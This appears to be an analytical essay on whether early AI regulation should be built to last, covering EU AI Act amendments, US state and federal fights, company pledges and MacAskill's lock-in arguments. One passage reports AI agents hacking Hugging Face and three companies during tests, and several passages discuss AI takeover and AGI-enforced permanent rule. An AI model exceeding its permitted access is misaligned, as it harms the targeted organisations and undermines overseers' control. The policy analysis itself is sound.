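The EU's AI Act, which applies in all 27 member countries, came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, expected major regulations to become harder to update once the Act was law, but the EU amended it within two years.

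The main change was a delay to the rules for high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring and for some medical devices. Makers of these systems have to manage risks, keep records and show that the systems meet the Act's requirements. The amendment moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to begin.

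According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the burden on companies was heavier than expected because technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late. The Council, where the member governments vote, put more weight on competition. In its press release (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*), a minister from Cyprus called the amendment a decisive step towards a more competitive European Union. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*).

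A delay like this can weaken a rule's future support. Companies that prepared early for the high-risk duties spent money sooner than they had to, so more companies may wait next time. In RAND's carbon model, firms likewise invested less once they learned that the government did not keep to the prices it announced. Nobody has yet measured whether this is happening with the AI Act. The new dates are fixed, however, which gives companies something firmer to plan for.

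The amendment also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators added it after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act on large developers, gained wider powers over systems built on those developers' models. But the EU also softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and it removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. Maltzman and Shipan's measure treats all amendments alike, so it would not show that this one strengthened some parts of the Act and weakened others.

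The amendment did not change the rules for general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. These rules had applied since August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendment left existing duties in place. Developers of all such models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed a voluntary code that helps them show they comply, but Meta had not.

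Developers had the code to follow, while makers of high-risk systems were still waiting for their standards. This is a simpler explanation than the one Coate and Morris would give, that duties are less likely to be weakened or undone once companies have paid to meet them.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from model developers, test their models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The office sent its first formal questions later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act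 Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, a year after the duty to do so began.

The office also had a serious case within weeks. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during security tests. Both developers told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the AI Office was looking into both developers' incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as the first test of enforcement. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree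 about how far the Act reaches in such cases.

By late November the Commission was still collecting answers. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. Campaigners urged the EU to be ready to go as far as fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to check what developers report, because the most demanding duties depend on developers' own statements.

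Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. That period runs until February 2027. She was predicting path dependence, and her prediction will take years to test.

### State laws

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The states, meanwhile, introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies.

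New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for yearly independent audits from 2028. California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. An audit rule might create supporters for itself, as the previous section's example suggested. But no developer has yet had to buy an audit under the Illinois law, so auditors have had little reason to organise to defend it.

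Colorado weakened its 2024 AI Act before the law took effect. The act was meant to stop AI from discriminating against people in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the federal Justice Department challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had voiced doubts when he signed the original act, and the legislature had already postponed it once.

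### Attempts to override the states

Developers and the White House have pressed for federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. The dates below come mostly from the EPIC article and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

| Date | Attempt | Result or position |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, inside a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
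| December 2025 | An executive order to sue states and withhold some broadband money from them | It cannot repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | A White House plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | It needs an act of Congress |
| June 2026 | A House draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years | A narrower bill followed in July |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on safety disclosure, audits and incident reports | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |
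| November 2026 | An outline of the rewritten bill | Stricter state laws would survive |

The White House plan would let states enforce general laws on fraud and child protection, and decide where data centres go. But states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* reports that supporters of pre-emption had failed twice to attach it to unrelated bills before they tried to add it to a package on children's online safety.

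Many of the people who stopped the override were defending states' power to make laws more than any particular AI law. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, played a key part in defeating the 2025 attempt, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia opposes a broad override, although he had to withdraw his own AI safety bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he objects even to a three-year freeze, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Some people therefore defend state AI laws for reasons that do not come from the laws themselves. They could also vote to weaken their own state's law, as Colorado's legislators did.

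State laws may still have changed what the industry will accept. In May 2026, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said that differences among state laws make pre-emption harder the longer Congress waits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). Those differences also frustrate companies that operate nationwide, so each new state law gives them more reason to want a national one.

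Proposals in Congress to stop state AI laws have become stricter for developers over time. In 2025 Congress considered stopping state laws without putting national safety rules in their place. The House draft of June 2026, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, combined a freeze on state laws with national rules. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed independent auditors every six months. Breaking the rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have written the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, with $300 million over three years.

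Both the audits and the freeze in that draft would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. As with the imaginary Carbon Charge Act, a renewal vote would show whether anyone valued the audits enough to lobby for them. But developers would also be lobbying to renew the freeze, so it would be hard to tell whether the audits or the freeze had won the votes.

Trahan released her outline on 19 November, sixteen days after Democrats won both houses of Congress. It proposes a minimum standard that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats will need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require, and President Trump can veto what they pass. These obstacles make it as hard for Congress to override state laws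 as to impose a strict federal law on developers.

### Promises by companies

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

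Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause on its own. It would have lost customers by pausing while its rivals carried on, so its competitors were the businesses most certain to gain from the pledge. The public might also have gained from slower development, but it could not enforce the promise. The pledge lasted about two and a half years, and Anthropic can still choose to pause without it.

Anthropic kept a different limit under strong pressure. According to Asterisk, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Defense Department retaliated and tried to label the company a supply chain risk. So companies do not always abandon promises that are hard to keep. The consequences of refusing a government customer are also easier to predict than those of stopping research while competitors advance, which may partly explain why Anthropic kept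 this limit and not the other.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. No court can enforce it. Meta signed the accord, but as of July it had still not signed the EU's code, which is backed by legal duties.

The accord could help or hinder later legislation. A company that has hired an auditor and set up a committee has less to lose from a law requiring both. But it can also tell Congress that the problem is already being handled. Two months after the signing, it is too early to know which effect will be stronger, or whether the auditors will find anything a company has to act on.

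### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political funds fought over AI rules in the congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future supports a single, light national standard. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports stricter oversight. Its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million during the campaign, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

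| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races still open | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First supplied its own total. We can learn little from Leading the Future's higher success rate, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that the group's advertisements often discussed subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity without mentioning AI, and that Meta had set aside $65 million for state-level politics.

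Alex Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator. Leading the Future helped defeat him in a Democratic primary for Congress in June, months before the law was due to take effect. This was a kind of self-undermining feedback, since other legislators could see what might happen to them if they wrote a similar law. But his opponents spent less on the race than Public First did, so money alone does not explain the result.

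The attack on Bores also led two of its funders to decide against further donations. Brockman had given 25 million dollars and planned to give the same again, but withdrew the second gift after OpenAI's employees objected strongly. Ron Conway said he would not donate again. The legislators who wrote Colorado's original AI Act and a major Californian AI law both won seats in the House with Public First's help.

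Leading the Future spent more than 2 million dollars on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but came out in favour of state AI rules that the fund's donors oppose. The fund had more in common with Obernolte, whom it backed in his primary as a proven champion on AI, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. A few such allies may help the fund even if it cannot get its own law passed, because blocking a bill in Congress takes far fewer votes than passing one.

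Anthropic's role is unusual because developers rarely pay for stricter rules on their own products. It pledged 20 million dollars to Public First in the same month that it dropped its pause promise. A company might do both because it worries about safety but will accept only limits that also bind its rivals, or because it expects strict rules to hurt its rivals more. In either case, Anthropic's support for stricter rules did not result from the new state laws, because it had argued for stronger oversight before most of them existed.

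### Elections, competition and incidents

Elections explain the clearest reversals. Biden's order ended because his party lost the presidency, and Trahan changed her bill after her party won Congress. AI's role in the second result is harder to judge. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but the question combined fear of AI with anger about data centres, which many people blame for higher electricity bills. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* describes a voter backlash against the industry, but also national conditions that worked strongly against Republicans. A president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections.

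Competition as an explanation fits two other cases better. European governments said they wanted a more competitive economy when they postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, and Anthropic's new policy refers directly to the company's lead over rivals. But the EU would have had trouble enforcing those duties regardless of competition, because the technical standards for them were not ready.

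The EU began enforcing its model rules in August 2026 because legislators had chosen that date in 2024, not because of that summer's incidents. The incidents did give the AI Office its first serious case, and they probably added to public concern in the United States. More than two dozen House members from both parties have since formed a group to work on AI safety and respond quickly when a system malfunctions. Incidents can attract supporters to a rule without giving anyone a lasting stake in it, and it is too soon to know how many of these new supporters will stay interested.

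None of the five cases yet shows an AI rule creating a group that then saved the rule, which is what the theory predicts. The state laws come closest. By June 2026, members of both parties had paired the freeze on state laws with national audits. The summer's incidents and the election came later, so they cannot explain that step. Pressure from a growing number of state laws might explain it. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote might too, because it had shown that a moratorium with nothing in return could not pass.

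Better evidence will take time. Developers must start complying with the RAISE Act in 2027, and the EU's high-risk duties begin in December of that year. If Illinois keeps to its timetable, its auditors will have been working for about a year when the next American president takes office in January 2029.

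## Whether early AI policy should be built to last

People who write the next AI rules have to decide whether to try to create a constituency that would keep those rules in force. A durable rule could keep a dangerous technology under control through several governments that opposed the rule. It could also hold a country to a mistake its legislators made before anybody understood the technology.

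### The case for acting early

The usual argument for durable rules is that the chance to make them may pass. AI developers will be richer and better organised in ten years if their business keeps growing. Opponents of regulation can also try to make their own preferences last. For example, the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have lasted longer than two presidential terms. If legislators refuse on principle to bind their successors, less scrupulous people may do it instead.

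The philosopher William MacAskill gave a more far-reaching reason in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks several developments that are fairly likely this century could shape society for as long as civilisation exists. He was responding to the view that the effects of nearly everything we do will fade over thousands of years, and that only human extinction is sure to have lasting effects. He estimates that this century's events will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI taking control.

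He also argues that many people who doubt this already rely on the same kind of judgement. An AI that displaced humanity would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who calls that a lasting loss is judging that one future civilisation would be worse than another. MacAskill sees no strong reason why we could make that judgement about AI but not about, say, a world dominated by China instead of the United States.

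His argument builds on *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. *AGI and Lock-in* uses "lock-in" more broadly than economists do, for any moment after which there are far fewer ways a feature of society could plausibly turn out. This definition includes cases where a ruler could change the laws at no cost but never will.

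### How AI could make institutions last

MacAskill's Forethought essay describes how the world's dominant power could keep a constitution in force for ever. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcement the AGI's goal. Every police and military robot would follow the AGI's rulings. Copies stored in many places would protect the AGI against disasters. As later versions learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that they still had the same goal. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to confirm that they would obey the treaty.

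Death has always limited how long one person can rule. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A government could also design the next generation of minds, artificial or biological, to agree with it, and would then have no need to spy on them. Designing minds this way could do harm even without a dictator. Moral views may improve partly because young people grow up with different ones, and a well-meaning generation that designed its successors to share its values might end that process. People might also edit their own minds, for instance to make a religious belief impossible to doubt.

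Governments have lost power because of new inventions, natural disasters, their own mistakes and foreign armies. MacAskill expects advanced AI to make all of these less disruptive. Forecasts would improve, and a society that had discovered nearly everything would face few surprises. A single dominant power would have no foreign rivals to fear. Even without such a power, borders might stay fixed if defence became much easier than attack. He thinks this could happen in space, where whoever first claimed a star system might keep it indefinitely.

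A government would not need all these powers at the start. It might be able to secure its rule for only ten years, but use that time to secure another twenty, and use those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how the government's risk of losing power changes over time. The table assumes, for illustration, a risk of 10 per cent in the first ten years.

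| How the risk changes | Chance of still ruling after 70 years | After about 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent in every ten years | 48% | Practically zero |
| 10 per cent in each period, and each period is twice as long as the last | 73% | 35% |
| Periods double in length, and the risk halves from one to the next | 83% | 81% |

In the last row, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of ruling for ever. The first row has a constant risk, as in Tarsney's model of how effects fade. MacAskill's argument needs a pattern of risk closer to those in the other two rows, so it depends on whether AI would let a government keep lowering its yearly risk for many centuries.

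He thinks the founders of the United States may already have achieved something like this. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries. If the country is first to build superintelligent AI, it could write those values into institutions that AI enforces. The same reasoning is the best argument for making an early AI law durable. The law would only have to last until people built more permanent institutions and carried it over into them.

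### Doubts about permanence

Nothing in politics has been permanent so far. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still comes to rest. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but not that ours will. For that claim he relies on his list of mechanisms, and nobody has yet built an institution that uses them.

Holden Karnofsky had also argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he named this claim as a weak point of his argument in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. He called his treatment of it hand-wavy and said it was backed by only some informal notes by Riedel, with no in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel co-wrote, later made the case at much greater length.

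An AGI-enforced constitution would also require its designers to give an AI exactly the goal they intended, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Even an AGI with the intended goal would have to rule on matters its designers never imagined. It might have to decide whether a person who makes ten thousand digital copies of herself gets ten thousand extra votes. If the constitution does not cover the question, the AGI's answer could last as long as the constitution's own provisions, even though nobody chose it.

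A society that makes its beliefs impossible to revise may fall behind societies that keep learning. This would matter less if defence were much easier than attack, because a stagnant society could still hold its territory. But as MacAskill acknowledges, castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage. Distance could also weaken central control. Settlements a hundred light years apart would wait two centuries for a reply, and their values could diverge while they waited.

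Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a review of MacAskill's earlier book, criticized him for taking no interest in the institutions that keep a society's values diverse, such as freedom of speech and schools that differ in their teaching. If one set of values could become permanent, protecting such institutions would be an obvious precaution.

MacAskill's argument therefore has mixed implications for somebody drafting an AI law in 2026. If permanent rule becomes possible, permanent mistakes become possible too. Governments have a strong reason to stop anybody from acquiring enough power to rule permanently, but a much weaker reason to make a particular safety test hard to repeal.

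### The case for keeping options open

The Collingridge paradox is that early rules are the easiest to impose but also the least informed, which is a reason for caution as well as for speed. In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues see the paradox in AI, which develops much faster than laws change. They also warn that a government that panics about one new ability may regulate it in a way that locks in something worse.

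*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes easing this problem by having governments restrict AI very little for now but spend heavily on being able to regulate it later. The paper assumes a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It also assumes that nobody can yet foresee AI's risks and benefits, that its military uses will force governments to oversee it, and that the necessary institutions take years to build. If so, a government that waits for proof will start too late, and any detailed rules it writes now will probably be the wrong ones.

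Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They also think that regulation is harder to change than people expect, so a country that commits to one approach may have trouble switching to another. They agree that early policies tend to last, but treat this as a reason for caution.

Most of their proposals would help governments learn about AI. Developers would report on their most advanced models, employees could warn officials of dangers without losing their jobs, and governments would hire more experts and test models themselves. The burden on companies would be small. Winter and Bullock calculate that the reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Independent audits would follow once the reporting worked.

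They would spend almost without limit on such measures. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of helping justifies the cost when so much is at stake. But this reasoning would justify almost any expensive programme with a small chance of helping, so a government cannot use it to decide which one to fund first.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take a similar approach to national security. They warn that countries may race to build AGI because each expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy draws on the Cold War, when a country whose missiles could survive a surprise attack had less reason to fire first. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The country would neither try to win the race nor try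 to slow it down, and its later leaders would have as many choices as possible.

However, a government can lose options while it studies them. Developers will keep gaining customers and political allies, and a power to regulate that still exists in law may become politically unusable. Similarly, the growth of private insurance in the United States made public health insurance harder to achieve. The offices that gather knowledge also need defenders, and few voters will fight for a testing office's budget after several years without an accident.

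### Lasting goals and changeable rules

A possible compromise is to make the goal permanent and the rules provisional. A law might commit a country to keeping advanced AI under human control and let a regulator decide every two years which tests developers must run. This would be an adaptive policy if it stated in advance which findings would change the tests.

Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which AI models a law covers, because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can. California's SB 1047 shows why this is attractive. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on an earlier model whose final training run apparently cost less than 6 million dollars. If the bill had become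 law, the legislature would have had to pass another bill to cover such models.

But Winter and Bullock think legislators added the fixed figure, which earlier versions of the bill did not include, to assure start-ups that the law would affect only very large businesses. A figure that an agency could lower the following year would have done little to reassure them. Making a bill more flexible can therefore lose it support before it passes.

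The EU's AI Act combines both approaches. Officials can update its annexes and procedures, but its core definitions are fixed. The Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them. It is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one, and officials cannot solve that problem by updating an annex.

Another way to build in flexibility is a trigger, which brings a rule into force only if a stated event occurs. For example, a law could require much tighter security for any model that can break into well-protected computers without human help. Developers might accept such a law more readily while none of them knows whose model will be first. Once a model came close, people would argue about whether the event had occurred rather than what to do about it. Developers that ran their own tests could influence the answer, so the government would need its own testers.

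The compromise has a weakness, because the procedure for improving a rule can usually be used to weaken it too, for example by removing a test instead of adding one. Legislators can make weakening harder by choosing a default that keeps the rule in place when nobody acts. For example, a test could stay in force until the regulator shows that another is better, rather than lapse every three years unless parliament renews it.

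Legislators could also let the regulator tighten a rule alone but require parliament's consent to loosen it. That would protect a good rule from a hostile minister, but it would make an overly strict first rule just as hard to loosen. How much harder it should be to loosen a rule than to tighten it still depends on how much we trust the first decision, which was the original disagreement between the two sides.

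Investment makes the compromise even harder. In the yearly audit example, auditors with expensive tools may resist better tests, while auditors who expect frequent changes may not invest enough to become defenders of the audit. The general goal of keeping AI under human control may also lack defenders, because few people earn a living from it.

A government could reduce this conflict by paying auditors for each serious fault they find, whatever method they use. Auditors would then earn money by finding faults without depending on any one method, although they might be tempted to exaggerate small faults. The government could also train experts whose skills remain useful when the tests change.

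### Choosing what works in many futures

Researchers who use robust decision making often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing a policy that does well enough in most futures. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines this rule from a philosophical perspective. The rule is appealing because a policy that looks best on one guess about the future may be disastrous on another that fits the evidence equally well.

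The invented scores below rate three AI policies out of 100.

| Policy | AI progress stalls | AI advances and is dangerous | AI advances and is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licences | 40 | 90 | 30 |
| Testing, with triggers for stricter rules | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| No special rules | 90 | 5 | 95 |

If a score of 50 is good enough, only the testing policy is good enough in all three futures, although it is never the best. To choose the policy with the highest average score, an analyst would need to estimate the chance of the dangerous future. If she thought the other two futures equally likely, she would choose no special rules when that chance was below 27 per cent, testing when it was between 27 and 56 per cent, and strict licences when it was above 56 per cent.

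Mogensen and Thorstad's first challenge is that robust satisficing may depend on probabilities. Often no policy is good enough in every scenario, so the analyst has to compare how wide a range of scenarios each one succeeds in. If she gives equal weight to every possible chance of danger from 0 to 100 per cent, they average out to 50 per cent, which is the kind of single estimate she had said was impossible.

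Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that an analyst who counts estimates could deny that any of them is the true one, because the evidence is too thin to support an exact figure. The weights would then measure how widely a policy is acceptable, without implying that one estimate is correct. They are not sure how many people this will persuade. This reply also doesn't help an analyst who counts futures instead, as RAND usually does, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

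Their second challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for a policy that is only good enough. The analyst could instead choose the policy that is best across the widest range of estimates. In the example, licences are best on 44 per cent of the range, testing on 29 per cent and no special rules on 27 per cent. She would therefore choose licences, even though they score only 30 or 40 if the danger never appears.

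Mogensen and Thorstad answer with a comparison to an election in which each estimate is a voter. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. The mixture wins. If the ballot then offers two versions of the mixture, its supporters may split into two groups of 30 per cent, and the tax wins with the same 40 per cent. Robust satisficing resembles an election in which people may vote for every option they find acceptable. Splitting the mixture into two versions is then less likely to change the result, because its supporters can vote for both.

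The choice still depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 50, testing's average score passes across the whole range of estimates of the danger. With a pass mark of 70, testing passes on only 20 per cent of that range, while licences pass on 36 per cent. A government could therefore choose the pass mark that favours the policy it already wants. Mogensen and Thorstad also point out that the method is too new to check against its long-term results.

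Comparing policies under many combinations of assumptions may be useful for showing which facts matter to a decision. In 2000, Robalino and Lempert used 1,611 such combinations to compare a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, and both together. They found that using both was better than a tax alone if two things were at least moderately likely: severe climate damage, and an economy in which technologies improve with use or people learn about them by adopting them. People who disagreed about the policy could then see which of these assumptions they disagreed about.

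### Binding later voters

Many of the people who vote in 2040 will have had no say over the laws of 2026. If they cannot repeal one of those laws, people who left office long ago will still be governing them. This objection to lasting policy is especially strong for AI, because later voters will probably know much more about it than the legislators who wrote the first rules.

Many policies have lasted by giving people reasons to continue them. Congress could bring back controls on air fares, for example, but airlines would resist and passengers would probably lose money. An AGI-enforced constitution, by contrast, would leave citizens unable to change it even if they all wanted to.

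Some arrangements fall in between. Canada and Alberta can each still repeal their own carbon pricing law, but whichever government did so would have to pay the full cost of their joint contracts with investors. That cost is small enough to leave voters a real choice. If it were half the national budget, voters would still have the legal right to repeal the law but could hardly afford to.

A government could also control what people believe, which would take away their power to judge a policy. Roosevelt wanted workers to feel that they had earned their pensions, but workers could still change their minds. If a government designed its citizens' minds to approve of it, as MacAskill fears, it could win every election even if the elections were free.

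Supporters of durable rules can answer that some limits protect later voters. Winter and Bullock, who generally prefer flexible rules, see promise in a law that would let officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Such a law would protect voters' power to replace their government, but it would need to be hard to repeal, because a government that wanted to cancel an election would have reason to repeal it first. The same argument does not justify making a particular audit method hard to change, because a country that chooses the wrong method can still hold an election and correct it.

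Flexible rules raise their own democratic problem because they move decisions from elected legislators to officials, who sometimes skip public comment to act faster. The US Supreme Court has recently limited Congress's power to delegate such decisions. Winter and Bullock would give agencies narrow powers and have Congress and the White House supervise them. They decided against recommending wider emergency powers because a government could use these to entrench itself. But White House supervision would let a hostile president weaken an agency's rules without a vote in Congress.

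Inaction can bind later voters too. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so Winter and Bullock thought it would be unlikely to reverse a broad ban on state AI laws. If voters in 2035 want to regulate AI but cannot get a bill through Congress, an earlier decision to wait will have limited them.

### Where the positions disagree about facts

Much of the dispute depends on how likely legislators are to choose the wrong rule and how likely their successors are to weaken a good one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that legislators have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right rule today, and that having the wrong rule, a badly weakened rule or no rule would each do society 100 units of harm.

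| Choice | What can go wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a permanent rule now | There is a 40 per cent chance that it is wrong | 40 |
| Pass an easily changed rule now | If it is wrong, correcting it costs 30. If it is right, a later government weakens it with probability *w* | 12 + 60*w* |
| Wait until the right rule is clear | Waiting costs 10 if a rule eventually passes. With probability *c*, opponents prevent any rule | 10 + 90*c* |

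The changeable rule is better than the permanent one if *w* is below about 47 per cent, and waiting is better than the permanent one if *c* is below about 33 per cent. If *w* were 30 per cent and *c* were 50 per cent, the changeable rule would cost 30, the permanent rule 40 and waiting 55.

Nobody has measured *w* or *c* for AI. State laws that pass narrowly often survive for decades, which suggests a low *w*, but several AI rules have lost major provisions within two years. The value of *c* depends partly on how danger first appears. Winter and Bullock expect clear and imminent danger to make regulation politically unavoidable, which would bring the opportunity back. But it might not return if the first clear danger were a company or government that AI had already made too powerful to restrain.

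Waiting also helps only if legislators learn something in the meantime. If AI changes faster than researchers can study it, legislators in 2030 may understand the systems of that time no better than legislators now understand today's. The table's last row would then be too optimistic, because the right rule would never become clear.

Whether early AI policy should be built to last also depends on the size of the first developer's advantage. MacAskill expects AI to improve so quickly that a country with a small lead could soon become dominant and entrench itself. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that even a modest advantage in managing AI's risks could grow into a decisive one, so a country that adopted AI later but suffered less disruption could overtake the early leader. If Jackson is right, governments will have more chances to correct their first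 decisions.

Finally, people disagree about when AGI will arrive. In 2025 MacAskill cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave it a 77 per cent chance of arriving by 2045. If AGI is twenty years away, a testing method written into law in 2026 will probably be obsolete by then, while a well-run testing office could still be useful. If it is three years away, neither will have had much time to build a constituency.
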